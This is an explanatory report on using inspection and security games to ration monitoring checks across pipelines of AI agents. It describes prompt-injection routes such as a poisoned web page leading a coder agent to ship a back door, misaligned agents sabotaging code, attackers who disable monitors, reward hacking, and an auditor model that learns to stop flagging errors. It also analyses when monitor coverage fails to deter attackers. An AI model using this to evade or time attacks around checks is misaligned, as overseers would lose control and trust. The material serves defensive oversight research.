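# Inspection games for allocating limited monitoring across pipelines of AI agents

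## Agent pipelines, scarce checks and where inspection games come from

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between two parties. The inspector must enforce a rule but can check only part of what the other party does. The other party may gain from breaking the rule, and chooses when and where to break it with the inspector's habits in mind. Game theorists built the first such models in the 1960s for arms control. Security games, a later family of models, deal with having too few guards to protect every place, and American security agencies have used them to schedule patrols since 2007.

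Groups of AI agents raise the same kind of problem. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search the web, run code or change a database. In an agent pipeline, several agents pass work to one another, and one can draw the pipeline as a graph whose arrows are messages. A message is anything an agent passes on, including text, code, a tool's result or an instruction. The inspector is whoever has to decide which messages to check. A check is one examination of one message by a program, a model or a person. The attacker is whoever gains when a bad message gets through.

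### A pipeline with six arrows

A small software company might run five agents. A web reader searches the internet and a mail reader goes through incoming mail, and both report to a planner. The planner instructs a coder, which writes to the company's code repository, and an analyst, which writes to its customer database.

| Arrow | What it carries | What a bad message could do |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader to planner | Summaries of web pages | Slip planted text into the plan |
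| Mail reader to planner | Summaries of incoming mail | Slip a forged request into the plan |
| Planner to coder | Programming tasks | Have the coder build something harmful |
| Planner to analyst | Data tasks | Have the analyst expose or alter the wrong records |
| Coder to repository | Code | Ship a back door to customers |
| Analyst to database | Changes to records | Falsify the records |

Suppose an outsider publishes a page recommending a software library that contains malicious code. The web reader summarises the page, the planner tells the coder to add the library, and the coder adds it. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a known attack that follows much the same path: outside content enters, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches a coder or an emailer with privileges the outsider lacks. They point out that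 each step can pass as valid on its own, and that only someone who follows the whole route can see the violation.

The survey distinguishes four positions from which an attacker can start. The first is outside the system, like that of whoever wrote the poisoned page. The second is that of a user who abuses legitimate access, such as an employee who gives the planner a dishonest task. In the third, the attacker controls one of the agents. This position also covers a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those of its developers, since a misaligned coder could put the back door in the repository without any outsider breaking in. In the fourth, the attacker controls shared machinery, such as the router that delivers the messages or the monitoring system. This is the hardest case for any checking policy, because the attacker might read the policy or switch it off.

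### What a check costs

It is possible, in a sense, to check everything. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety and security of multi-agent systems, includes a monitor that does this. After each agent produces output, the monitor sends every new message and tool call separately to a small judge model, GPT-5 Nano. The judge returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and by default the monitor blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. Blocking stops a tool call from running or removes a message from the conversation.

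A judge that checks every message adds 200 model calls to a 200-message run, and each call adds delay if the next agent has to wait for the verdict. The designers kept each call small by showing the judge only the current action, without the earlier conversation or the sender's identity. A judge shown an instruction to add a library therefore cannot tell that the idea came from a stranger's web page. The prompt does tell the judge what to block for each type of attack being tested, but an inspector in real use may not have that help.

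A thorough check would involve reading the history, tracing where a claim came from and perhaps running the code. That multiplies the number of tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill for model use. By auditing only selected points of a run, the method *BRA-Audit* (2026) used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than heavier guards such as debate among several models. Even with cheap judges, a company that screens all its messages lightly may still have to ration the deeper checks that would catch a careful attacker.

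False alarms set another limit. Under *ORBIT*'s rule, each one deletes honest work. A check that flags 2% of harmless messages would raise four false alarms on average in a run of 200 such messages. If the errors are independent, fewer than two runs in a hundred would finish without one.

If doubtful cases go to human reviewers instead, the reviewers' attention runs out. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe "approval fatigue", in which five agents turn one operation into five approval requests, reviewers start approving without reading, and an attacker can time a dangerous request for a busy hour. They drew up their list of threats with the help of generative AI and had a certified practitioner review it, so the mechanism is plausible but not backed by a measured rate.

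Four quantities describe any checking policy. The checking budget is the number or total cost of checks the inspector can make in a run or a period. Coverage is the probability that the inspector checks a given message. The detection rate is the probability that a check flags a bad message it examines, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a harmless one.

### Errors stay put, attackers move

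Checking most where most went wrong in the past is a sound way to use a limited budget against accidents, but it can fail against an attacker. Suppose the coder makes a serious slip in one message out of 100 and the analyst in one out of 500. If the inspector moves every check to the coder, the analyst still slips once in 500 messages, and the company catches more errors than before. But an attacker who notices the move will go through the analyst instead. The record of past failures is then a poor guide to the next policy, because it was gathered under the old one.

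Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use this difference to define their subject. They exclude quality control and the prevention of random accidents because nobody there acts strategically. They allow one link between the two, which is that reliability engineers sometimes deliberately assume equipment will fail in the most disastrous way. The mathematics then becomes that of a game against an adversary.

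The bridge matters for AI agents because an inspector often cannot tell whether a model that produced a bad message was scheming or merely wrong. Treating the model as an adversary is cautious, but a policy built for the worst case uses checks on arrows where honest mistakes are rare, so it catches fewer of the mistakes that actually happen.

### A game in one table

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In this example, which uses invented figures, the attacker controls the coder and the inspector watches one arrow, from the coder to the repository. A check always catches a bad message but lowers the inspector's payoff by 1. A bad message that gets through lowers the inspector's payoff by 10 and raises the attacker's by 4. If a check exposes the attacker, the attacker's payoff falls by 12, for example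 because the company shuts the coder down and finds out who tampered with it.

| | Attacker sends a harmless message | Attacker sends a bad message |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Inspector −1, attacker 0 | Inspector −1, attacker −12 |
| Inspector does not check | Inspector 0, attacker 0 | Inspector −10, attacker 4 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. In an inspection game, no pair of fixed actions is stable, because one player can always do better by switching. If the attacker always behaves, the inspector's best response is not to check, which saves effort. If the inspector never checks, the attacker's best response is to attack. The inspector should then check, which makes behaving the attacker's best response again.

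The stable outcome is a pair of mixed strategies, which are plans that choose among actions at random with set probabilities. If the inspector checks with probability p, a bad message earns the attacker 4(1 − p) − 12p on average, or 4 − 16p. This is zero at p = 1/4, so the attacker then does equally well by attacking and by behaving. If the attacker attacks with probability q, the inspector loses 10q on average by leaving a message unchecked and 1 by checking it. These losses are equal at q = 1/10. When the inspector checks a quarter of messages and the attacker attacks one time in ten, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. The inspector loses 1 per message on average, the same as if it checked every message.

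The inspector can do much better by moving first, which means committing to a checking probability in advance and letting the attacker respond to it. Suppose the inspector commits to coverage of 26%, which is hardly a change. Attacking now has a negative expected payoff, so the attacker behaves, and the inspector's only loss comes from the checks, 0.26 per message instead of 1. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves that commitment helps the inspector in every two-by-two game where the best responses form a cycle and the inspector, at the equilibrium coverage, prefers that the other side behave. The inspector commits to the equilibrium probability itself, the other side responds by keeping the rule, and the inspector ends up strictly better off while the other side's payoff stays the same. The literature calls this inspector leadership, or a Stackelberg game, after an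 economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

The attacker behaves when the inspector commits to a policy, but not in the ordinary equilibrium, where its good behavior would tempt the inspector to skip the checks. Commitment removes that temptation, but only if the attacker believes in it. Von Stengel describes this commitment as a "roulette wheel" that decides in each period whether to inspect, with odds that the other side can verify. By analogy, a random number generator and a fixed policy in the code might play that part in a pipeline. The theorem does not establish whether a language model, or a stranger planting text on a web page, would find out the odds.

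Some inspection games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The game in the table above is not zero-sum, because an unneeded check lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 without raising the attacker's. Commitment brings no extra benefit in a zero-sum game, since the best mixed strategy guarantees the same average result whether or not the opponent knows it. The zero-sum assumption suits an attacker who wants exactly what the inspector fears and who loses nothing else when caught.

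Deterrence depends heavily on the attacker's loss of 12. If that loss were zero, an attacker would expect to gain at any coverage below 100%. Checks would still intercept some bad messages, but they would deter nobody. The risk of detection may not deter a treaty violator who does not also fear consequences that outweigh the gains, a point Ikle (1960) examined in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. Someone who anonymously publishes poisoned web pages has little to fear from a blocked message and can publish another page.

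### From test bans to airport patrols

The first inspection games came out of the debate over banning nuclear tests. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) modelled an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use on a longer series of items or events. The items might come off an assembly line under a limit on arms production, and the events might be seismic tremors, any of which could be a secret underground test. Ordinary sampling theory assumes a fixed population, but Dresher allowed for a violator who tampers with it to lower the chance of detection. Avenhaus and Krieger regard his model as probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature.

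Dresher's game was zero-sum. In 1966 Michael Maschler gave the two sides separate payoffs and let the inspector announce a randomised schedule, which is known as inspector leadership. In von Stengel's extended version, the inspected party follows the rule while the inspector has inspections left and starts violating it once they run out.

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the field's history into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, researchers focused on the test ban and gave little thought to measurement error. The second phase began in 1968 with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which is verified by material accountancy. At the end of a period, inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material in a plant's books with the amount physically there. The two never agree exactly because every measurement has an error,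 so a gap may be noise or may mean that somebody has taken plutonium. If inspectors raise the alarm at every small gap, they accuse honest operators, but they miss thefts if they wait for a large one. Researchers therefore had to add the statistical concepts of false alarms and missed detections to their models. From 1985, they turned to newer treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and to the perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

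Accountancy is a game-theoretic problem as well as a statistical one because the inspected party supplies some of the numbers. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) starts from a statistical test and adds an opponent who can manipulate the data to hide a violation. An inspector of AI agents is in the same position when checking a message that the attacker wrote.

Nuclear inspectors also had to detect theft quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's stated aim is to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus and Krieger report the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn stolen material into weapon parts, which range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. A check that finds the theft later than that has failed. Pipelines have the same kind of deadline, though a shorter one, since finding the back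 door after the release reaches customers does not undo the harm.

Computer scientists developed security games separately. *Deployed ARMOR protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints on its approach roads and the routes of dog patrols in its terminals. The police could not be everywhere, and an adversary who watched a regular patrol could plan around it. Plain randomness would have wasted effort on unimportant places, so the program weighted places by how much harm an attack there would do, and allowed for several types of attacker with different aims. The US Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009 with a scheduler called IRIS, and the Coast Guard also adopted one, called PROTECT, according to the survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018).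 The fact that agencies adopted these schedules does not show how well they worked.

In the standard security game, a defender has too few resources to cover every target at once. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, which covers each target with some probability. The attacker learns these probabilities and strikes the target with the highest expected payoff. The airport's inspector therefore chooses where to look, rather than when to look as in Dresher's game.

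An inspector of agents has to decide both, but the handoffs between agents are not separate targets in the way that two airport roads are. Sinha and colleagues note that most security games assume the outcome depends only on which target the attacker strikes and whether the defender covered it. In a pipeline, a poisoned page that travels from the web reader to the planner, to the coder and into the repository passes through three handoffs after it is first read, and a check on any of them might stop it.

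### A research agenda for AI oversight

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), one of the groups with a long record in patrol scheduling, have made the most direct attempt to apply this theory to AI. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, they argue that AI developers should treat oversight as a security game, and they sketch three uses. The paper appeared in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a multi-agent systems conference in May 2026 and contains no experiments or new theorems.

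The first use is auditing training data. Developers tune models on human judgements of which answer is better, and a few hundred corrupted judgements can shift a model's behaviour. The developer commits in advance to a randomised audit that favours the most influential data, and the attacker chooses which data to corrupt. The second use is evaluation before release, where an auditing organisation has a limited number of reviewers, human or machine, to divide among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be frequent but minor while medical errors are rare but serious, so assigning reviewers by error count would misallocate them. The third use is deployment, where a company with several models of differing cost and reliability decides which model gets which task, on the assumption that failures will occur where protection is weakest.

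In the training-data proposal, the attacker corrupts data on purpose. In the other two, the attacker may also represent bad luck, much like the engineers' pessimism that Avenhaus and Krieger describe. Kim and colleagues prefer to focus on people and institutions, and they consider it a strength that the approach need not attribute agency to the model. Anyone worried about a scheming coding agent has to add that assumption themselves.

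They concede that real attackers rarely see an audit policy in full, but defend the assumption of an observant attacker as conservative, because a policy that survives partial leaks will probably survive milder conditions. This is reasonable for interception but can fail for deterrence, as the payoff table above shows. An inspector who commits to checking a quarter of messages loses 0.25 per message against an attacker who knows the policy, but 7.75 against one who wrongly believes that nobody is checking and so attacks every time.

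They list substantial difficulties. A security game needs payoffs, so a developer must estimate the causal effect of one corrupted judgement on the finished model, using noisy data and annotators who may collude. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests err in different ways, and no common framework yet treats them as resources of one defender. There are few records of real attacks, which makes it hard to learn how attackers make decisions. In deployment, the risks of each model are often unknown at the start, the range of tasks is open-ended, and the payoffs may shift while the system runs. They also observe that many tasks come in linked steps, and that it is unclear how to represent a weakness spread over several steps, as in the poisoned library example, as a target.

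The three proposals target pieces of training data, fields of application and tasks, not single messages. The deployment proposal comes nearest. The software company might use it to choose a model for its coder, but could not use it to decide whether to read the planner's next instruction before the coder acts on it. Research on agent security does little to fill this gap. Yang and colleagues find only a small literature on where to concentrate limited defences, and two of the four works they name harden systems generally without ranking the places to protect.

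## How often to check one kind of message

The inspector only has to decide how much of the code to check on the arrow from the coder to the repository. In the payoff table above, a check always catches a bad message. Real checks miss some, so a general version of the game needs a detection rate.

### Two formulas

Suppose the attacker gains g when a bad message gets through and loses L when a check exposes one. A check on a bad message finds it with probability d, the detection rate. Each check lowers the inspector's payoff by c, and each catch averts harm worth h. The model does not yet include false alarms.

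If the inspector checks a share p of the messages, a check exposes any given bad message with probability pd. Sending one therefore earns the attacker (1 − pd)g − pdL on average, which is zero when

p = g / (d(g + L)).

Below that coverage the attacker does best by attacking every time, and above it by never attacking.

The inspector's side works the same way. If a share q of the messages are bad, a check on a random message averts harm worth qdh on average and costs c. The two are equal when

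q = c / (dh).

If g = 1, L = 9, d = 0.5, c = 1 and h = 100, coverage is 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 20%, and the attack rate is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. The attacker makes 20 out of 1,000 messages bad. The inspector checks 200 messages, including four of the bad ones on average, and recognises two of those four. The attacker gains 18 from the 18 bad messages the inspector missed and loses 18 on the two it caught, so the attacker does no better by attacking than by behaving. The inspector loses 200 to checking and 1,800 to harm, a total of 2 per message.

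The 2% is also a break-even rate, whatever the cause of the bad messages. On average, a check averts more harm than it costs only if more than 2% of messages are bad.

The coverage formula gives a figure above 100% when the detection rate is below g / (g + L), which is 10% in this example. In that case, even checking every message would not deter the attacker. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. The state complies only if the chance of missing a violation is low enough, given its gain from an undetected violation relative to the sanction for a detected one.

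### The paradox of penalties

The inspector's checking rate depends on the attacker's gain and loss, and the attack rate depends on the inspector's payoffs. A harsher penalty for the attacker therefore changes the checking rate but not the attack rate.

| Attacker's loss L when caught | Coverage at equilibrium | Attack rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2% |
| 9 | 20% | 2% |
| 19 | 10% | 2% |
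| 99 | 2% | 2% |

This contradicts the standard economic account of crime, which Gary Becker set out in 1968. In his account, criminals weigh the gain from a crime against the probability of detection and the severity of punishment, so heavier sentences reduce crime. The political scientist George Tsebelis objected in 1989 and 1990 that police officers and prosecutors choose how hard to look, so the probability of detection is not fixed. When the penalty rises, crime becomes less tempting and inspection less worthwhile, so inspectors cut back until crime is as tempting as before.

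William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook challenged this argument in a 1990 exchange with Tsebelis, questioning whether a game that two people play once adequately models crime. According to *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), one of the objections was that the two sides might strike a deal under which the inspected party refrains from crime. Other theorists changed the inspector's side of the game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI training discussed below, cites work showing that rewarding inspectors can shift violation rates in counterintuitive directions.

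In a pipeline, the outcome depends largely on whether anyone cuts the coverage. If the company raises the attacker's loss from 9 to 19 and keeps checking 20% of messages, the attacker loses 1 per attack on average, so a rational attacker stops. The paradox appears later, when somebody notices months of clean results and moves the checking budget elsewhere.

The result also depends on who benefits from the penalty. Avenhaus models ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. At equilibrium, the operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. A higher fine therefore lowers both rates, because each catch earns the operator more. A company that shuts down a compromised agent receives no such payment, so its situation is closer to the one Tsebelis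 described.

The Munich figures also allow a rough test of the model. Avenhaus reports that the actual checking rate was close to the predicted one. The prediction for fare dodging was less accurate. At equilibrium, fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. This implies that inspectors caught dodgers about half as often as the model predicts. Avenhaus attributes this partly to the checks not being truly random, since habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

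### What people did in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox in an experiment with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The subjects earned money in a quiz, and the experimenters then split them at random into potential thieves and inspectors for 30 rounds. Each round had new groups of two thieves and two inspectors. A thief could take money from the other thief, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one thief and could spend 5 points to check, with a reward of 10 for uncovering a theft.

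The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. It rose midway through the first experiment and fell midway through the second, so that its effect could be separated from that of experience. A thief who was caught kept the 5 points and paid the fine, so L was 1 or 20, and the formula gives coverage of 83% under the low fine and 20% under the high one. Theft should have stayed at 50% under both.

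| | Predicted | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fine: thefts | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Low fine: inspections | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| High fine: thefts | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| High fine: inspections | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The ranges cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages. The higher fine led to fewer inspections, as Tsebelis's argument requires, but the drop was much smaller than the predicted 63 percentage points. Thefts also fell, which the equilibrium rules out. Both effects were statistically significant, and the effect on theft was stronger.

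To explain the gap, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who knew nothing of their opponents' payoffs and responded only to how often they had met a theft or an inspection. Without random noise, the simulated players matched the equilibrium on average, though their rates swung widely around it. The simulation resembled the human data when noise made up about half of each decision. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited. This explanation is possible, but they chose the amount of noise to fit the data, and heavy noise pulls every rate towards 50%.

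*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same pattern from the same number of people in a very similar game. The data probably come from the same sessions, so this hardly counts as a second confirmation. The paper also reports that the subjects learned slowly. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) examines the inspectors' incentives. In theory, a bigger reward for catching thieves should reduce theft without increasing inspection. Agarwal and colleagues, reviewing this line of experiments, conclude that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

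In the inspection game in *Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), theory predicts that fines on rule-breakers reduce violations, while bonuses for people who comply increase them. The second prediction is easiest to explain when the inspector pays the bonus, because checking someone who complied then costs more. Fines were effective in the paper's experiment. In a repeated game between an employer and an employee, Nosenzo and colleagues found that sanctions and rewards reduced shirking equally well when the employer could apply them only after an inspection; for the inspected party, losing an expected reward works much like a fine.

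All of these subjects were people playing for small sums. A language model's response to a penalty depends on its training and prompt, so neither the Leipzig figures nor the equilibrium can replace a test on the model itself.

### When being caught costs little

If L is zero, the coverage formula reduces to 1/d. With a detection rate d of 0.5, the required coverage is 200%, so no amount of checking deters the attacker.

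Full coverage would still intercept half of the bad messages in the example, and 20% coverage would intercept a tenth. How much to check then depends on whether the corruption rate exceeds the break-even rate. If an outsider corrupts 5% of the messages on an arrow, each check averts harm worth 2.5 on average at a cost of 1, so the inspector should check as many messages as the budget allows. If the outsider corrupts 1%, each check averts harm worth 0.5 on average, so the inspector needs a cheaper or more accurate check, or a different defence.

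A smaller penalty can deter the attacker if checks detect more attacks. When the inspector checks everything, deterrence requires the loss L to exceed g(1 − d)/d. At a detection rate of 0.5, the loss must exceed the gain from a successful attack, while at 0.9 it only has to exceed a ninth of that gain.

Someone who plants text on a web page usually risks little, but if caught they may lose an account, a domain with a good reputation or a trick that the company can now recognise. Preparing an attack may also take effort, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose the effort for each attempt is worth 0.6 to the attacker and a success is worth 1. Even without a penalty for being caught, the attacker gives up once checks stop more than 40% of attempts. At a detection rate of 0.5, this means checking more than 80% of messages. The effort required could discourage someone who needs weeks to prepare a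 targeted attack, but would hardly discourage someone who posts the same malicious instruction on thousands of pages.

What counts as a penalty for an AI agent depends on who the attacker is. If an outsider has taken over the coder, shutting it down means the outsider loses the value of the access and whatever it takes to regain it. If the model itself is misaligned, revoking its credentials penalizes it only if it has aims that continued access would serve. The inspector has to assume that it does, without being able to observe it.

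Halting the run is a milder measure that takes away the attacker's remaining opportunities but adds no further punishment. Von Stengel covers this case. Suppose a run has ten messages, the inspector checks two at random, and a check always detects corruption. An attacker who corrupts every message gets eight through if the run continues after each catch. If the first catch ends the run, the expected number falls to 8/3. The attacker still expects to gain, so the halt does not deter the first attack, but it prevents many of the later ones.

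A developer can also penalize a model in training by giving a low reward to behavior that a check exposed. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean that the training signal makes a behavior more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. The penalty works gradually, over many examples. Once training ends and the model's weights are fixed, catching the model in deployment changes its later behavior only if somebody feeds the result back into training or tells the model about it. A model trained against a fixed check may also learn to get past the check instead of behaving well, which researchers call reward hacking.

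### Announcing the coverage

In the running example, the inspector loses 2 per message at equilibrium but would lose only 1 by checking every message. Announcing the same 20% checking rate in advance removes this waste, by von Stengel's theorem above, which goes back to Maschler.

At exactly 20% coverage, the attacker gains as much on average from attacking as from behaving, so it may seem odd that announcing this rate works. Maschler assumed that an indifferent opponent would choose what suited the inspector, and he noted that slightly higher coverage would make the assumption unnecessary. Von Stengel's proof uses that remark. If the attacker responded to 20% by attacking, the inspector could do far better by announcing slightly more, so an attack at 20% cannot be part of a stable outcome. In practice the inspector would announce, say, 21%. The attacker would then lose 0.05 on average by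 attacking, and the inspector would lose 0.21 per message.

The theorem applies only if the inspector prefers a harmless message to a bad one at the announced coverage. An inspector of agents easily meets this condition, since at 20% coverage its average loss is 0.2 from a harmless message and 90.2 from a bad one. Munich's transport operator doesn't meet it, because at the equilibrium checking rate a fare dodger brings in as much in fines, on average, as an honest passenger pays in fares. In this model, the operator therefore gains nothing by committing.

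A commitment to checking is hard to keep when it succeeds, because once the attacker behaves, each check uses resources without catching anything and the inspector would do better to skip it. Von Stengel therefore attributes the result to the inspector's power to commit. In a pipeline, writing the checking rate into the code might provide some of that power, but only if a manager cannot quietly lower the rate when costs rise. The attacker must also know about the announced rate and believe it, and there must be a penalty for being caught. If that penalty, L, is zero, no announced rate will deter the attacker.

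Another weakness is that the inspector may misjudge the attacker. Suppose the inspector announces 21% coverage, but a successful attack is worth 1.5 to the attacker instead of 1. Deterrence then requires about 29% coverage, so the attacker attacks every time and the inspector loses almost 90 per message. Coverage of 40% would reduce the inspector's payoff by only 0.19 per message compared with 21%, and it would still deter if the attacker's gain were as high as 2.2 or the detection rate as low as 0.26. With these payoffs, the extra checks are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of such a mistake by more than about 0.2 percentage points. An inspector working from guesses is therefore better off setting coverage well above the estimated threshold than exactly at it.

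To show that compliance is stable, Avenhaus argues, one has to work out what a violation would bring. He makes this point in reply to a frequent complaint from arms control officials that game theorists assume a state will break a treaty it has just ratified. Likewise, an inspector can calculate what a back door would be worth to a coding agent that has done nothing wrong, without believing that the agent is planning one.

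### A solver and an auditor trained together

Agarwal and colleagues built an inspection game into the training of two language models, a solver and an auditor. The solver answers a task, and the auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. In their basic model, the solver gets some extra benefit Ω from a bad answer, for example because training has rewarded confident guesses. The solver receives r_A if an audit clears the answer or no audit takes place, and a lower reward r_M if an audit finds the answer bad. The auditor gains r_catch for catching a bad answer, and loses r_fp for a false alarm and r_audit for every audit.

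At the mixed equilibrium, the auditor audits with probability Ω / (r_A − r_M), and the solver behaves well with probability (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp). These are the two formulas from the start of this section in different notation, with perfect detection and a penalty for false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim this result is new, and they point out that it implies the paradox of penalties, in which a bigger penalty for the solver reduces auditing but does not change the solver's behavior.

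The developer wants a solver that behaves well and an auditor that rarely needs to act. That combination is not an equilibrium, because without audits the solver drifts back to bad answers. Training does not reliably settle into the mixed equilibrium either. However, models change gradually during training, so a developer who keeps adjusting the rewards may be able to hold them near the desired combination. This is the reason to try varying the rewards, but the theory includes no proof that training will converge.

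The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model by 2026 standards. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the program, and either wrote one test intended to make a faulty program fail or abstained. Hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. "Misaligned" here means that the program was incorrect, so the experiment is about guessing rather than sabotage.

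Training ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 steps for the solver followed by 75 for the auditor. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight reward schemes. Some encouraged the solver to abstain, and others encouraged the auditor to object. After the round, the controller scored the pair on held-out problems. A correct program that the auditor did not object to was worth 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected error −1. The controller favored schemes that had recently scored well, but kept trying the others.

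Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three baselines. In two, they trained the same pair with fixed rewards, using rewards of 0 and 1 in one and the default scheme from the controller's set in the other. In the third, they trained the solver alone for the same total number of steps.

| Training method | Wrong programs as a share of all answers, 200 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
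| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 and 1 | 60.8% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The reduction is 52% relative to the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent contest problems, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with 0-and-1 rewards. It also solved fewer problems than the 0-and-1 solver. Its overall score on the developer's scale was lower than those of the 0-and-1 solver, the solver trained alone and even the untrained model, because it abstained so often.

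Most of the improvement seems to come from knowing when to abstain. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer everything, 58% of its programs failed on the held-out problems and 85% failed on LiveCodeBench, close to the untrained model's error rates. On the problems where the solver would have abstained, the forced programs failed 86% and 99% of the time, so it was abstaining on the right problems. But abstention can go too far. A variant that trained the solver alone and rewarded it 0.1 for abstaining led it to abstain on 97.5% of the held-out problems. Its rate of wrong programs fell to 1%, so that rate alone would make the solver look much better than it was.

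The auditor's behavior under the fixed default rewards is the result most relevant to inspection games. By the 46th round it was abstaining 99.7% of the time, and almost every error went undetected. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved and the auditor no longer had enough incentive to check. That explanation is very unlikely to be complete, since the solver still got about 60% of the held-out problems wrong at the end. The default scheme also deducted 2 from the auditor's reward for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for abstaining on a faulty program. An auditor that often wrote poor tests would therefore have learned to abstain however many errors there were.

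Each result comes from a single training run. The success is also hard to attribute to the controller's choices. The controller used each of the eight schemes between 8 and 11 times and ended with almost the same estimate for all of them, so one that switched at random might have done as well, and the three baselines do not rule this out.

For tasks without hidden tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a safeguard they have not yet tried. A trusted judge, such as a human, would review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random reviews would expose some of the auditor's misses so that training could penalise them, and the auditor could no longer gain just by staying silent. The penalty would still have to be large enough to deter the solver, and the judge would have to reject bad answers more often than good ones.

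## Dividing checks among messages of unequal value

When several kinds of message share one checking budget, each check on the coder leaves one fewer for the analyst. Always checking the most valuable message lets an attacker who learns of this policy strike the second most valuable one without risk. Security games, the models used for the airport patrols, address this problem.

### Targets, payoffs and coverage

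A security game starts from a list of targets, which in a pipeline can be messages. Each target has four payoffs: one each for the inspector and the attacker if it is attacked while covered, and one each if it is attacked while uncovered. Coverage always helps the inspector and hurts the attacker. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which an attack on a covered target is worth 5 to the inspector and −10 to the attacker, while an attack on an uncovered target is worth −20 to the inspector and 30 to the attacker.

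The inspector chooses a coverage vector, which lists the coverage of every target. With m checks, the entries can add up to at most m. If a successful attack on an uncovered target pays the attacker U, an attack on a covered one pays C, and the coverage is c, the attacker expects

cC + (1 − c)U.

The attacker strikes the target where the attacker's expected payoff is highest. The same formula gives the inspector's expected payoff, using the inspector's own payoffs for that target.

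If the attacker strikes only once, the inspector's strategy affects the result only through each message's probability of being checked. Suppose the inspector has two checks for four messages. It could check the coder and the analyst in half of the runs, and the planner and the web reader in the other half. It could also pair the coder with the planner and the analyst with the web reader. Either way, each message has a 50% chance of being checked, so the attacker does equally well. The inspector can therefore set one probability per message instead of one per combination of messages. With ten checks and 100 messages, that means setting 100 probabilities instead of about 17 trillion. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that a random choice among combinations can produce any set of message probabilities that fits the budget.

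The price of this simplicity is that the model ignores harm that travels downstream.

### Equalising the most attractive targets

Four messages from one run of the software company's pipeline differ in value to the attacker. A bad write by the coder is worth 10, a bad write by the analyst 6, a bad instruction from the planner 4 and a bad summary from the web reader 2. The company loses whatever the attacker gains. It can check one message per run, and a check always catches a bad message, which leaves both sides with 0.

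Kiekintveld and colleagues solve such games with an algorithm called ORIGAMI. It sorts the targets by what they would pay the attacker if uncovered, then raises coverage on the most attractive one until it is no better than the next. From then on it raises both together until they are no better than the third, and so on. To bring a target's expected payoff down to x, the inspector needs coverage of

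c = (U − x) / (U − C),

which is 1 − x/U when a caught attack pays nothing.

| Attacker's best expected payoff | Coder | Analyst | Planner | Reader | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 3.87 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.00 |

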